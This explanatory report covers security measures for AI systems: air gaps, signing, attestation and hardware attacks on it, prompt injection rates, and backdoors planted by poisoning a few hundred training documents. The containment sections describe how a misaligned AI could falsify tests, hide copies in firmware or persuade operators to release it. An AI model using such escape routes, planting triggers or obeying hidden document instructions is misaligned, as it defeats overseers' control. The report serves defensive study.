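# Remote-injection resistance and air-gapping as safety measures for AI systems: what they protect against and where they fail

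## What remote tampering, air gaps and termination controls are

An AI system is resistant to remote injection if nobody without physical access can insert code, model weights, data or commands into it. Air-gapping aims to achieve this by removing every wired or wireless connection between the system and outside networks. A termination control, such as a switch that cuts the power, is a way to stop the system without relying on its cooperation. It matters most when the other protections have failed.

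Air gaps, termination controls and protections against remote tampering can conflict. An intruder could send commands over the same network connection that a developer can use to send corrections, so an engineer who removes the connection blocks both.

### What an intruder could change

Suppose a company runs a language model on a few of its own servers, and its staff type in questions and read the answers. The model's behavior depends above all on its weights, the numbers learned in training, and the weights depend on the training data. Running the model also requires ordinary code: an operating system, chip drivers, and libraries that load the weights and do the arithmetic. The inputs include the staff's questions and any documents the system fetches to answer them. Administrators also need a command channel to install updates, change settings and shut the system down.

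Remote injection means inserting something into any of these parts from a distance and without authority. New weights can change the model's behaviour everywhere at once, and nobody can spot the change by reading the billions of numbers involved. Altered code can falsify the answers even when the weights are untouched. Data poisoning means planting material in training data so that the trained model misbehaves. It takes effect only when a model is trained on that data, which may be long afterwards. Prompt injection needs no break-in, because the attacker hides instructions in material that the system will read, and the system follows them as if its operator had given them. The command channel is the most valuable target, since whoever controls it can usually replace everything else.

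A full-size AI data centre has the same parts in larger quantities. Guo and Tomlinson (2026), in *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, divide it into zones for computing, storage, access and management. They consider the access zone more exposed than the one in a scientific supercomputer, because it accepts user requests and lets the storage systems fetch datasets from outside.

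Tampering changes an AI system from outside, unlike threats in which a thief copies the model's weights or the model exceeds its operator's limits, for example by sending a copy of itself to another machine. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US research organisation RAND, introduced a widely used scale for AI security that initially covered only the theft, copying or mimicry of weights. It excluded data poisoning and any prompt injection that does not end in running code. A thief who has the weights needs little else to use the model. RAND put the cost of running a leading model of the day at under half a cent per thousand tokens (pieces of words), and none of the developer's restrictions would bind the thief.

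The choice of defence depends on whether the threat involves data leaving the system or entering it. Frontier weights fill terabytes, so a hard limit on how fast data can leave the building should greatly slow a thief, although the experts RAND interviewed argued heatedly over how well such limits work. A limit on outgoing data does not stop a forged command or a poisoned document from entering, and either may be only a few lines long.

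### Who might do it

Computer security has long distinguished between outside and inside attacks. *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2* (Shirey, 2007) defines an outside attack as one that an unauthorised user starts from beyond the security perimeter, and an inside attack as one by someone who has authorised access but uses it in ways that the party who granted it did not approve. Remote attackers are therefore outsiders, while a bribed or disgruntled employee who misuses their access is an insider.

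Suppliers fit neither description well. A data centre buys chips, software libraries, cloud services and training data. If one of these has been altered, it still arrives as an ordinary delivery, and the buyer's own staff bring it in.

The newest potential attacker is the AI model itself. Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017), in *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, wrote that a badly motivated system might try to falsify its developers' tests, hide dormant copies of itself in device firmware, or break into computers on the internet. In the conference talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025) urged developers to treat their models as a new type of insider, with a degree of autonomy that existing insider programmes have never had to handle. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) also classifies a misaligned model as a new type of insider, though its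 first draft contains no measures specific to such a model.

These sources can combine. A remote attacker who hides an instruction in a web page works through the model and gains whatever access the operator gave it.

The protections also differ. Signing a file attaches a cryptographic mark that shows who approved the file and that it has not changed since. In attestation, a device proves cryptographically its identity and what software it is running. A sandbox is a restricted computing environment in which an AI system's actions run. A one-way link, or data diode, is hardware that lets data pass in only one direction. Besides a physical switch, two controls can stop a system. A remote override is a channel through which an authorised party can stop or change the system from a distance. An expiring licence is a permission to run that lapses unless an authorised party renews it. In principle,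 these measures cover the four sources of threat as follows.

| Protection | Remote attacker | Insider | Compromised supplier | AI model itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signing and attestation | Strong: unapproved code, weights and commands do not run | Weak against anyone who can sign | Weak if the supplier signs the altered part | Strong against changes to its own code or weights |
| Screening of training data and inputs | Partial | Weak | Partial, for bought-in data | None |
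| Sandbox | Partial: limits what a hijacked model can reach | None | Weak | Partial: only as strong as its software |
| One-way link | Strong in the blocked direction, none in the other | Weak | Weak | Strong only where the link blocks outgoing data |
| Air gap | Strong | Weak | Weak | Strong against escape by network, none against falsified tests |
| Physical termination control | Limits damage after detection | Weak if the insider controls the switch | Limits damage after detection | Strong, if people notice in time |
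| Remote override | Limits damage, but adds a channel to attack | Weak if the insider can issue the commands | Limits damage after detection | Partial: fails if the connection fails |
| Expiring licence | Limits how long a hijacked system runs | Weak if the insider can renew it | Limits how long an altered system runs | Partial: fails if the model can forge a renewal |

Babcock and colleagues did not consider disconnection sufficient because of the gaps in the air-gap row. Researchers can disconnect an AI from the internet when they test it in a laboratory, but it can still reach the tests, the monitoring systems and the hardware, and it might modify the hardware to persist there.

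Every row about stopping a system also assumes that people agree on who may stop it. The legitimate operator is the person or body entitled to change or stop the system. This might be the developer, the company that bought the system or a government, and these can disagree.

### Grades of isolation

A firewall, the weakest common form of isolation, filters traffic between networks according to rules. An attacker can get through by finding a permitted route or a fault in the filter. A sandbox isolates a single program by using the operating system or a virtual machine (a simulated computer) to block the program's attempts to reach outside files and networks. Firewalls and sandboxes are both forms of logical isolation, in which software or settings enforce the separation while a physical connection remains.

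Babcock and colleagues searched a public database of vulnerabilities and found a critical one from the previous two years in every major sandboxing and virtualisation product they looked at. They were particularly worried about the graphics chips that AI depends on, because the drivers are complicated and need low-level access to the hardware. The specific vulnerabilities they found will be long gone nine years later, but Guo and Tomlinson still list breakout, in which an attacker escapes from a virtual machine or similar container to the computer underneath, among the threats to AI data centres.

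A one-way link is built with no return path for data, so a software fault cannot open one. An outbound link can deliver logs to a monitoring team without letting commands in. An inbound link lets questions and updates in and keeps the model's weights from leaving, but it offers no defence against poisoned material.

A full air gap leaves no link of either sort. Shirey requires that the systems have no physical connection and that data cross "only manually, under human control". The glossary's example is two computers on opposite sides of a room, with a person carrying a disk between them. Data still crosses an air gap, because a system that nobody could load anything onto would be of little use, but the gap adds a human decision to each transfer.

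In everyday use, the term "air gap" is broader. TechTarget's *air gapping*, a reference entry for IT staff, includes "logical air gaps", where encryption and access rules separate systems on the same network. These are not air gaps by Shirey's definition. Thiergart and colleagues call a network air-gapped even if encrypted links join its sites over long distances. The difference matters in practice because a logical gap fails if its software or settings fail, and supposedly isolated test environments did fail in 2026.

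### From secret files to confined AI

Organisations that handle secrets at several levels keep a "high side" and a "low side" on separate equipment, and a person who moves data between them may have to reclassify it. Operators of power stations, railways and nuclear plants adopted similar separation because an intruder could do physical damage. That separation is eroding in industry. Australia's cyber security agency, ASD's ACSC (2026), noted that industrial control systems are increasingly connected, although many were designed for safety and reliability rather than cyber security. The last of the eight principles in the accompanying international guidance, NCSC's *Secure Connectivity Principles for Operational Technology (OT)*, is to prepare an isolation plan in advance.

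Writers on advanced AI took up isolation for another purpose, to contain the AI itself. In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers discussed a "leakproof" singularity, in which people would keep a very capable AI inside a simulated world. He noted that observers who learn anything from such a system have already let information out. Two years later Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom examined the "oracle", an AI that only answers questions, and Roman Yampolskiy treated confinement as a computer security problem. Yampolskiy's proposals, as Babcock and colleagues summarise them, included a protocol that leaves no room for hidden messages and a classification of exchanges by how much information they share. Much of the worry was that a persuasive AI might talk the person at the terminal into releasing it, so the strictest schemes limited its output to a few yes-or-no answers in shuffled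 order.

Babcock and colleagues thought that few working researchers would put up with this, and sorted containment measures by cost. Heavy containment (the yes-or-no answers, or a data centre in a very inaccessible place) would suit a superintelligent system, but any developer in a race who adopted it would fall behind. Medium containment keeps costs within the same order of magnitude, for example by preventing the AI from accumulating information about its researchers between runs. Light containment includes firewalls, sandboxes and virtual machines. They also wanted tripwires, which are monitors that shut the system down when they detect an anomaly, such as code running where it should not. They warned that developers who see too many false alarms may switch the tripwires off.

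Some critics considered confinement hopeless, including the writer Vernor Vinge, who called it "intrinsically impractical" in the long run. Babcock and colleagues agreed about the long run, but they wanted to use containment to test AI systems while researchers worked on making them safe without it. Thiergart argued similarly in 2025 that no specification can hold a superintelligent system indefinitely, but a strong one gives researchers more time.

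### RAND's security levels

RAND graded security measures by the resources of the outside attacker, whereas the confinement papers graded them by the intelligence of the confined AI. It drew on interviews with 32 experts to define five grades of attacking operation, OC1 to OC5 (for "operational capacity"), and five security levels, SL1 to SL5. Each security level should withstand the attack grade with the same number, so SL3 should withstand OC3. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a later RAND report on protecting research know-how, reprints the definitions. The budgets in them are upper limits for a single operation.

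| Level | Attacker | People and time | Budget | Starting position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | OC1: amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days | $1,000 | No infrastructure, no access |
| SL2 | OC2: professional opportunists | One capable person, several weeks | $10,000 | Personal infrastructure, no access |
| SL3 | OC3: crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months | $1 million | Major infrastructure, no access; insiders have access but far fewer resources |
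| SL4 | OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people, a year | $10 million | Vast infrastructure, state resources |
| SL5 | OC5: top-priority operations by the top such institutions | 1,000 people, several years | $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades |

Each grade of attacker has the abilities of those below it, so a state that wants the weights can also recruit an insider. RAND therefore calls for independent layers of security, with two at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. At SL5, weights outside production use sit on a network with no external connection. An attacker could still reach them, because RAND's list of 38 ways to reach the weights includes digital access to air-gapped networks.

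The experts largely agreed about the lower levels but split over the higher ones. Some believed the SL3 measures would stop anyone, while others believed no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. The definition of SL5 is correspondingly cautious, covering a system that "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most" such operations. No developer states its level publicly. In May 2025, Thiergart guessed, based on dealings with the companies, that most leading developers were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4.

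In 2024 RAND judged SL5 out of reach. By August 2026, RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) had concluded that data centers that run trained models could already reach SL5 with one-way links and other proven technology, provided the operators accepted limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access. Such limits also apply to the owners. Under the 2024 description of SL5, engineers may not connect an outside device to the isolated network, even to debug a critical fault in production.

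## Checking that code, weights and commands are authorised

Suppose the company with a few servers gets its model from an outside developer, who has just trained a better version. The update, a new weights file and the code to run it, might arrive over a network or on a disk carried across an air gap. Either way, the company wants to know that the developer approved these files and that nobody has changed them since.

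### Hashing and two-person approval

The developer first runs each file through a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short number, commonly 256 bits long. Changing a single weight out of billions produces a completely different number. Some files must share a hash, because there are more possible files than hashes, but nobody knows a practical way to find two that do for a modern hash function. An intruder would need such a match to swap the file unnoticed at this point. It is much easier to alter the weights on the developer's own machines before anyone computes the hash, and every later check will then protect the altered version.

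Two people then approve the release. Thiergart and colleagues require this for operations on the most sensitive models and on the keys that protect them, and at least one of the two must hold the highest of five vetting grades. They require two people because they believe private companies cannot vet staff well enough to rule out a spy. They accept either an approval workflow or a scheme in which neither person holds enough of the secret to act alone. An intruder then needs two accomplices, two sets of stolen credentials, or one altered file that fools both approvers. Fooling both is probably the easiest of these if they look at the same summary on the same screen.

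*Governable AI* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to signatures from any M of N authorised people. An intruder must control M of them to forge an approval, but N − M + 1 people can block a legitimate change by refusing to sign or losing their keys. For a given N, raising M therefore makes unauthorised changes harder but legitimate corrections easier to block. With five signers, a rule requiring four signatures means that forging takes four people and blocking takes two, while a rule requiring two reverses those numbers. Under the US government guidance that Thiergart and colleagues build on, organisations should weigh the risk of obstruction where safety depends on an immediate response, as it may with a stop command.

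### Signing on an offline machine

Signing uses a pair of keys. The private key makes signatures and the public key checks them, so the developer can hand the public key to anyone. Wang and colleagues write the check as an equation:

verify(sign(hash(A), private key), public key) = hash(B)

Here A is the file the signer approved and B is the file that arrived. The two sides match only if A and B are identical, assuming that nobody can find two different files with the same hash. Some common signature schemes return a yes or no instead of the hash, but the logic is the same.

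Whoever controls the private key can make any file look approved, and every machine with the matching public key will accept it. A signing server on a network is therefore an obvious target. An intruder who can send the server a file and get a signature back does not need to steal the key.

*Governable AI* closes that route with signing terminals, which are separate offline computers that their owners can leave switched off when nobody is signing. The private key is stored in a chip inside a USB device that the signer keeps. To sign a file, the signer plugs the device into the terminal and starts the signing program. The terminal computes the file's hash and passes it to the chip, which signs it and returns the signature. The chip can generate a key pair, export the public key and sign a hash, but it has no function for exporting the private key. The signer then copies the file and its signature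 to the target machine. The copying doesn't need a secure channel, because any change in transit makes the signature check fail.

An intruder would have to get hold of the USB device, tamper with the terminal, or give an honest signer a bad file. The chip signs whatever hash it receives, so a corrupted terminal could show the signer one file and send the chip the hash of another. The terminals therefore have their own security chips, which check the signing program before it runs.

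An attacker could not realistically guess the key instead. Wang and colleagues calculate that if each of the world's 8 billion people ran a 128-core processor, searching all 256-bit keys would take about 6 × 10⁴⁷ years. That figure overstates how secure signatures are, because the schemes they name (RSA-3072, ECDSA and Ed25519) can be attacked faster than by trying every key, and a large enough quantum computer would break all three. In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, a design study for chips that can prove how their owners use them, Petrie and Aarne (2025) prefer signatures that would withstand attacks by quantum computers.

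### Checks at start-up

The company's server now has the files and their signatures. Its check of them is reliable only if its own software is intact, because altered software could skip the check. Secure boot addresses this with a chain of signature checks. Code fixed in the hardware checks the firmware, the low-level code that runs a device. The firmware checks the operating system, and the operating system checks the programs it loads, including the one that verifies the weights.

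AI accelerators, the specialised chips that do the model's arithmetic, have firmware too. Thiergart and colleagues want them to accept only firmware the manufacturer has signed, even if an intruder fully controls the server around them. The chip's other protections all depend on its firmware, so an intruder who replaced the firmware could turn off memory isolation, encryption and attestation.

To get past secure boot remotely, an attacker needs the manufacturer's signing key or a flaw in the code that checks signatures. An attacker with physical access to the device can also use electrical interference. Petrie and Aarne note that interference at the right moment can make a bad signature pass, and that designers respond by repeating important steps and comparing the results.

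An intruder may also get past a signature check by installing an old version of the firmware, which stays validly signed even after someone finds a security hole in it. Reinstalling that version reopens the hole. Devices with rollback protection store a version number and refuse anything older. This check can also stop the owner from going back to an old version when an update is faulty.

*Governable AI* depends heavily on this chain. It lists nine ways its safeguards could fail, and in seven of them a hostile AI attacks the safeguards directly. For those seven, the argument relies on the security chip working as designed and the AI having no physical means of attack. Even if both conditions hold, an operating system that a start-up check has shown to be unmodified may still contain a fault that somebody exploits later. Wang and colleagues assume an adversary who has read all the source code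 and can find every vulnerability in it, so start-up checks offer little protection from that adversary unless the software is also free of faults.

### Attestation and the host processor

So far the server has only checked itself. The developer may want to verify the server remotely before releasing the key that decrypts the weights, and attestation is meant to provide the evidence for this.

*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how this works on a recent generation of NVIDIA's graphics processors (GPUs), the most common accelerators. In this arrangement, which the industry calls confidential computing, the model runs inside a trusted execution environment. The hardware isolates this environment and encrypts its memory with keys that the server's operating system never has. At launch, the hardware hashes the software it is loading and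 signs the result with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. The developer compares the hashes with the ones it expects. The GPU also produces a report, and it releases its session keys only after the whole chain has been verified.

An intruder could defeat remote attestation by stealing an attestation key from a genuine device or by diverting the connection. Researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden found that a user's computer can verify a legitimate server and then send its encrypted data to a compromised one without detecting the switch, according to SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026). The researchers tried seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented the diversion. The systems affected include the one Meta uses for private AI processing in WhatsApp. The underlying problem is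 that attestation identifies the software but provides little information about which machine is running it, or where.

Current accelerators also cannot be verified independently of the CPU that manages the server. Thiergart and colleagues point out that memory isolation and code verification on Blackwell depend on a trusted execution environment in that CPU. *C8s* (2026), a design for running protected workloads on many machines, likewise anchors attestation in the CPU. NVIDIA's earlier H100 left the GPU's main memory and the direct links between GPUs unencrypted. The Blackwell-generation B100 encrypts both, according to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), but this does not help much if an intruder can forge the CPU's part of the attestation evidence.

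In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) extracted an attestation key from an Intel server that Intel's system rated as fully trusted and up to date. They used physical access to the server's memory and second-hand equipment costing under $1,000, whereas earlier work had put the cost at around $170,000. With the key, they could sign false reports on any machine. They passed NVIDIA's attestation while running GPU work with no protection, and they presented a report from a different computer's GPU as their own.

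Attackers can carry out this attack without breaking into a data centre. They can take the key from a server they bought themselves, then use it to persuade a distant developer that an unprotected machine is safe for the weights.

The chipmakers do not plan to fix it. Intel's security announcement *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats that such physical attacks are out of scope, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for planning no mitigation. Intel also told the researchers that an update cannot change how existing processors encrypt memory. Chuang and colleagues therefore recommend defences outside the chip. Users can demand proof that the hardware is in a secure location, or keep a list of individual processors known to be in secure locations and accept only those. In the example, the developer would record the identity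 of each of the company's processors before installation and release the weights only to machines that contain them.

Later results in 2026 support the same conclusion. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) describes a small device that someone can install in minutes to drop updates to a server's memory. The processor then keeps using old data, which still decrypts correctly because encryption keeps data secret without proving that it is current. The researchers used this to forge attestation reports on Intel's system. In November, The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) described two attacks that let a malicious cloud host read data from virtual machines under AMD's protection. One of them, Mior, also lets the host change the machine's memory and forge its attestation.

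How much this matters depends on who owns the building. A developer that runs its own guarded site can keep strangers away from its servers, and Thiergart and colleagues require two cleared people in the protected areas at all times. A developer that puts its weights in someone else's data centre has to trust the host, a situation confidential computing was supposed to improve.

### Tamper-evident and tamper-resistant hardware

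If the chip's maker doesn't defend against physical attack, someone else has to, usually by putting the hardware in an enclosure. A tamper-evident enclosure shows afterwards that someone has opened it, while a tamper-resistant one is difficult to get into. Petrie and Aarne are most interested in a stronger kind of tamper-resistant enclosure, called tamper-responsive, which detects an intrusion and permanently disables the accelerator before the intruder can extract its keys.

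If a server arrives from the supplier with a broken seal, the company's staff can refuse to load the weights. If somebody opens the server after the weights are loaded, the broken seal only shows that the weights may have been stolen, whereas a tamper-responsive enclosure could still protect them. Petrie and Aarne make a similar distinction in discussing how countries or companies could prove that they keep agreements about AI development. Tamper evidence is enough to check past use if inspectors can visit, but a promise about future use needs a tamper response, because otherwise the owner could break open the enclosure and keep using the hardware.

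Tamper evidence is cheaper and probably quicker to build, since it needs no battery or self-destruct mechanism. Inspectors of nuclear materials already use seals and round-the-clock cameras, and data centres generally have the cameras. Some Cold War seals were apparently breakable, but an attacker would struggle to open thousands of accelerators unnoticed. That difficulty helps an arms-control inspector more than a developer whose whole model could leak from a few machines.

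An intermediate method derives a secret key from physical properties of the enclosure, such as the electrical behaviour of a mesh in its walls. Cutting a wall changes these properties, so the device can no longer reproduce the key. This method works without a battery, but producing the key may take seconds, while an active sensor can respond in milliseconds.

The best commercial enclosures protect small cryptographic devices. Petrie and Aarne reported in April 2025 that four products held the highest US government rating and that nobody had publicly broken any of them, although researchers had broken an older IBM device. It is unclear whether these enclosures would stop a state attacker. An AI accelerator is much harder to enclose because it gives off more heat. Thiergart and colleagues nevertheless want to protect the computing cores and memory as well as the small circuit that stores the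 keys, because data has to be unencrypted while the chip works on it.

No enclosure helps if the manufacturer, or someone inside its factory, altered the chip before it was sealed. Petrie and Aarne suggest publishing the designs of the security components and comparing them with scans of randomly chosen chips. They also suggest fitting three security processors from different makers and following the majority, though they warn that this might let one compromised processor sabotage the chip.

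New hardware also takes years. Petrie and Aarne roughly estimate one to four years to add security features to all leading accelerator designs, and another 2.7 to 3.9 years before older chips stop being useful for frontier work. Thiergart and colleagues, who want SL5 to be achievable by 2028 or 2029, list the availability of suitable accelerators as an open question.

### Programs and commands after start-up

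Once the new model is running, the company still has to control which other programs run beside it. An approved list limits a machine to the programs on the list, whereas computers normally run anything that isn't blocked. Thiergart and colleagues apply this to the inner zones that hold the weights, where every program must be tested and signed before it runs. They also ban interactive coding in those zones. An approved tool that runs whatever a person types into it would let people run code that isn't on the list.

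Full human review is a heavy burden on researchers, so the standard allows code to run without it in the outer parts of the isolated network, where AI models may write and run their own experiments in confined environments. To run something next to the weights, an intruder must get it approved or find a fault in a program that is already approved.

Attackers might also combine approved programs. Thiergart and colleagues warn that a compromised host could leak data by calling individually harmless operations in a certain order, and that current accelerators have no mechanism to prevent this. Firmware could check the order of operations, as it does in Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design. Another remedy is to bundle the operations into larger units and verify that none of them can leak data, alone or together. It is not yet clear that either would work for the full range of training and research.

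Administrators can sign commands as they sign files, including a counter or time in each one so that nobody can record an old command and send it again. An AI system issues its own commands too often for a person to sign each one. *Governable AI* proposes a separate computer between the AI and the equipment it controls, which checks each command against rules that people have signed. In the paper's example of a self-driving car, the AI can request any steering angle, but if the angle is too sharp for the car's speed, the computer substitutes the maximum the rules allow. A hijacked AI could still give harmful commands that the rules permit.

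All these checks happen when software loads or a command arrives, but an intruder may be able to change the contents of memory afterwards. One way is Rowhammer, in which very frequent access to some memory cells disturbs their neighbours and flips bits from 0 to 1 or back. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) was the first paper to show this on a separate graphics card, producing eight flips on an NVIDIA A6000. A single flip can make one weight enormous if it hits the wrong bit, and one flip was enough to cut accuracy by 56% to 80% across five image-recognition models. Checking the signature of the weights file would not detect this, because the file on disk is unchanged.

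The attack assumed that error correction, which detects and repairs flipped bits, was off. The researchers' project page, *GPUHammer*, recommends turning it on, which can reduce speed by up to 10%. NVIDIA gave the same advice.

A second attack from the University of Toronto, GPUBreach, turned memory faults into full control of the host computer in under 20 seconds. University of Toronto Mississauga's *U of T researchers discover graphics card vulnerability* reports that the attack used a flaw in NVIDIA's driver to get past the IOMMU, a standard safeguard that limits which parts of a computer's memory a graphics card can reach. The team also changed one instruction in a widely used NVIDIA library, and the accuracy of major image-recognition models fell from up to 80% to roughly zero. The models answered about as fast as before, so an operator watching only for slowdowns would have missed the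 change.

Error correction stopped GPUBreach but not the next attack, GPUThor. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* calls GPUThor the first attack to defeat error correction on NVIDIA GPUs. It gave an ordinary program full administrative control on four models of workstation card. NVIDIA issued new guidance on 21 August 2026, which OSG (2026), a research computing consortium, summarises for its members. NVIDIA advises operators to use error correction and the IOMMU together, watch for memory errors and unexpected resets, and review who shares each GPU. Since each safeguard has now failed on its own, using both seems the least an operator should do. A driver update alone does not fully fix the problem.

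These attacks are a worse problem for shared cloud machines than for the isolated company, because all three require the attacker to run a program on the GPU, which a list of approved programs is supposed to prevent. The researchers also produced the faults on workstation cards, whose memory differs from the high-bandwidth memory in leading AI accelerators. High-bandwidth memory may still be vulnerable, since Lin and colleagues mention earlier laboratory tests that caused bit flips in an older generation of it. NVIDIA recommends its data-centre products where security matters most.

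### What a signature cannot show

A signature proves who approved a file but doesn't prove that the file is safe. If a developer signs weights that someone corrupted during training, the company will receive those weights unchanged, and each check described above will pass.

For ordinary code, the people who approve an update can at least read what they are signing. Thiergart and colleagues require testing before signing for this reason. With weights, approvers depend on tests of the model's behaviour, and a model that misbehaves only in rare circumstances may pass them. *Governable AI* has a similar limit. Its proof assumes that people can write adequate safety rules, and Wang and colleagues treat that adequacy as outside the paper's scope.

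Signing training data has the same weakness: a valid signature on a dataset is no evidence that the text inside it is harmless.

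## Attacks carried by the data an AI system reads

Suppose the company's assistant is running approved code and weights, and an employee asks it to summarise a supplier's maintenance manual. The manual contains an instruction for any AI reading it to end the summary with a pancake recipe. A person would skip the instruction or wonder how it got there, but the assistant may well add the recipe.

### Why a document can act as a command

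A language model receives its input as one long sequence of tokens. The software around it joins the operator's standing instructions, the employee's request and the text of the manual, and the model predicts what comes next from the whole sequence. Special markers show where each part begins, and developers train their models to give the operator's and user's words priority over a document's. But nothing in the model's computation enforces this learned priority, so a sentence in the manual can affect the output just as a sentence in the request would.

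Ordinary software often separates data from commands more firmly. A well-written database program never runs a customer's name as a command, so it doesn't matter what a malicious customer types in that field. A standard language model has no input field with this protection. It can't simply ignore the manual, because it needs the contents for the summary, and on another day the employee may want it to follow the manual's instructions.

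Signing the manual doesn't help, because the odd sentence was already in it when the supplier signed it. An air gap doesn't help either, because an employee carries the file across for the assistant to read. A virus scanner looks for harmful programs, so it won't flag a file that contains only English.

An air gap limits what the attacker gains. On a connected machine, a hidden instruction might get the assistant to email private files to a stranger. Without a network, the attacker can only cause damage inside the isolated system and can't see whether the attack worked, but the damage could still be serious. Thiergart and colleagues expect models to handle security engineering and sensitive AI research, and the threats they list include inputs that mislead a model while it reviews code. If the model then approves a flawed program, the company may install it.

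### How often hidden instructions work

Developers now publish failure rates for these attacks. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), GPT-5.6 had a low failure rate against direct attacks, which arrive through the chat, but indirect attacks, which arrive through tools and outside content, succeeded more often. The sentence in the manual is an indirect attack, so the higher failure rate is the relevant one.

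Some of the recent improvement comes from automated attackers. OpenAI trained a model called GPT-Red to send an attack, observe how a GPT model responds and try again. This training used as much computing power as some of the company's largest runs of post-training, the stage that turns a raw model into an assistant. OpenAI then used GPT-Red to help train its production models. It credits this with a sixfold drop in GPT-5.6 Sol's failures on the company's hardest benchmark, though that benchmark covers direct attacks. OpenAI says the later GPT-6 Astra is significantly more robust still.

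Anthropic's results depend heavily on the environment the model works in. In February 2026 tests of Claude Opus 4.6, summarised by VentureBeat, none of 200 injection attempts succeeded in a constrained coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface with extended reasoning switched on, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. Within 200 attempts, the attacker succeeded 78.6% of the time without extra safeguards and 57.1% with them.

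Repeated attempts help an attacker, but less than they would if they were independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that attacks on the older Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred, on a benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan. With an independent 4.7% chance each, at least one of a hundred attempts would succeed more than 99% of the time (1 − 0.953¹⁰⁰). This is probably because some combinations of task and attack almost never work while others work quickly, so a low average can hide a task on which the assistant is easy to hijack.

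Newer models resist prompt injection better. In July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reported that resistance to prompt injection improved most in its tests of agents, across coding, computer use and web browsing. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported similar or better results on every prompt-injection test. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands*, reports that the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 largely matches Anthropic's frontier models against attackers who adapt to its responses. Haiku does worse than Opus 5.5 on a Gray Swan benchmark, where most of its remaining weakness is in graphical computer use. Most of the Haiku tests left out the additional safeguards Anthropic uses in production, so the model may be harder to hijack in practice.

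Single-attempt rates are probably the better guide for an isolated company. Each attempt has to arrive in a file that somebody carries in, and the attacker can't see the result and adjust. This advantage shrinks if the attacker can rehearse on the same model elsewhere.

### Poisoned training data

A hidden instruction affects a model only while the text containing it is in the model's context window, but poisoned training data changes the weights, so its effect can last as long as the model is in use. An attacker who poisons training data usually wants to create a backdoor, which leaves the model behaving normally until a trigger phrase appears.

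Researchers used to assume that an attacker would have to control some percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%, which would make large models hard to poison because they train on so much text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), a team that included researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (weights) from scratch, each on about 20 tokens of text per parameter. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to each training set, with gibberish following a trigger phrase in each document. They also trained the two smallest sizes on half and double the usual amount of text, and ran every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

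The attack failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250. The models wrote normally until the trigger appeared, then produced gibberish. The researchers measured the gibberish by perplexity, which rises as text becomes less predictable. They counted a rise of more than 50 as a success, and the successful attacks produced rises above 200.

The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this gave it no protection. Its 250 poisoned documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of its 260 billion training tokens. If the attack had required poisoning 0.1% of the training data, the attacker would have had to plant 260 million tokens, roughly 600 times as many.

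The team found the same pattern in fine-tuning, the later training that adapts a finished model. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-3.5 Turbo to refuse harmful requests but comply when the trigger was present. Even when they raised the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000, the attack's success still depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. The Llama models kept refusing when the trigger was absent, and their scores on standard capability tests barely changed, so a company that tested such a model before accepting it would probably not notice the poisoning.

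Planting a few hundred documents on the public web looks feasible. Souly and colleagues cite a 2023 estimate by Nicholas Carlini and others that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of the tokens in Wikipedia. That would poison about 0.27% of Dolma, a typical training dataset. This share is well over a thousand times larger than the one that was enough to poison the 13-billion-parameter model.

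It is less clear how dangerous the resulting backdoors would be. Producing gibberish is simple, and a backdoor that makes an agent sabotage a particular kind of project might take more examples to teach. In a separate experiment, the team planted a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German, and further training on clean text slowly weakened it. They did not test whether backdoors from the first stage of training survive realistic post-training, and they consider earlier evidence on this inconclusive. The models were also small by frontier standards, so applying the result to much larger ones is an extrapolation, although nothing in the range they tested suggests that larger models are easier to defend.

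If the isolated company's model was poisoned in this way, it happened before the developer signed the weights. The air gap then helps only if the trigger never appears in an incoming file. A trigger can be an odd phrase that contains no instruction, so a filter for hidden instructions could miss it.

### Screening incoming data

Thiergart and colleagues propose that all data from outside first go into a staging area physically separate from the internal systems. Automated detectors there check it for poisoning, attempts to bypass a model's restrictions, and other content meant to mislead a model. Data that passes can move inside, and the rest goes into quarantine, where people clear or reject it.

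The sequence applies to anything a model might take as input, including images, audio, source code and configuration files. The thresholds are stricter for training data and infrastructure code. The organisation also records which version of the detector screened each item, so it can rescan old data when detection improves significantly.

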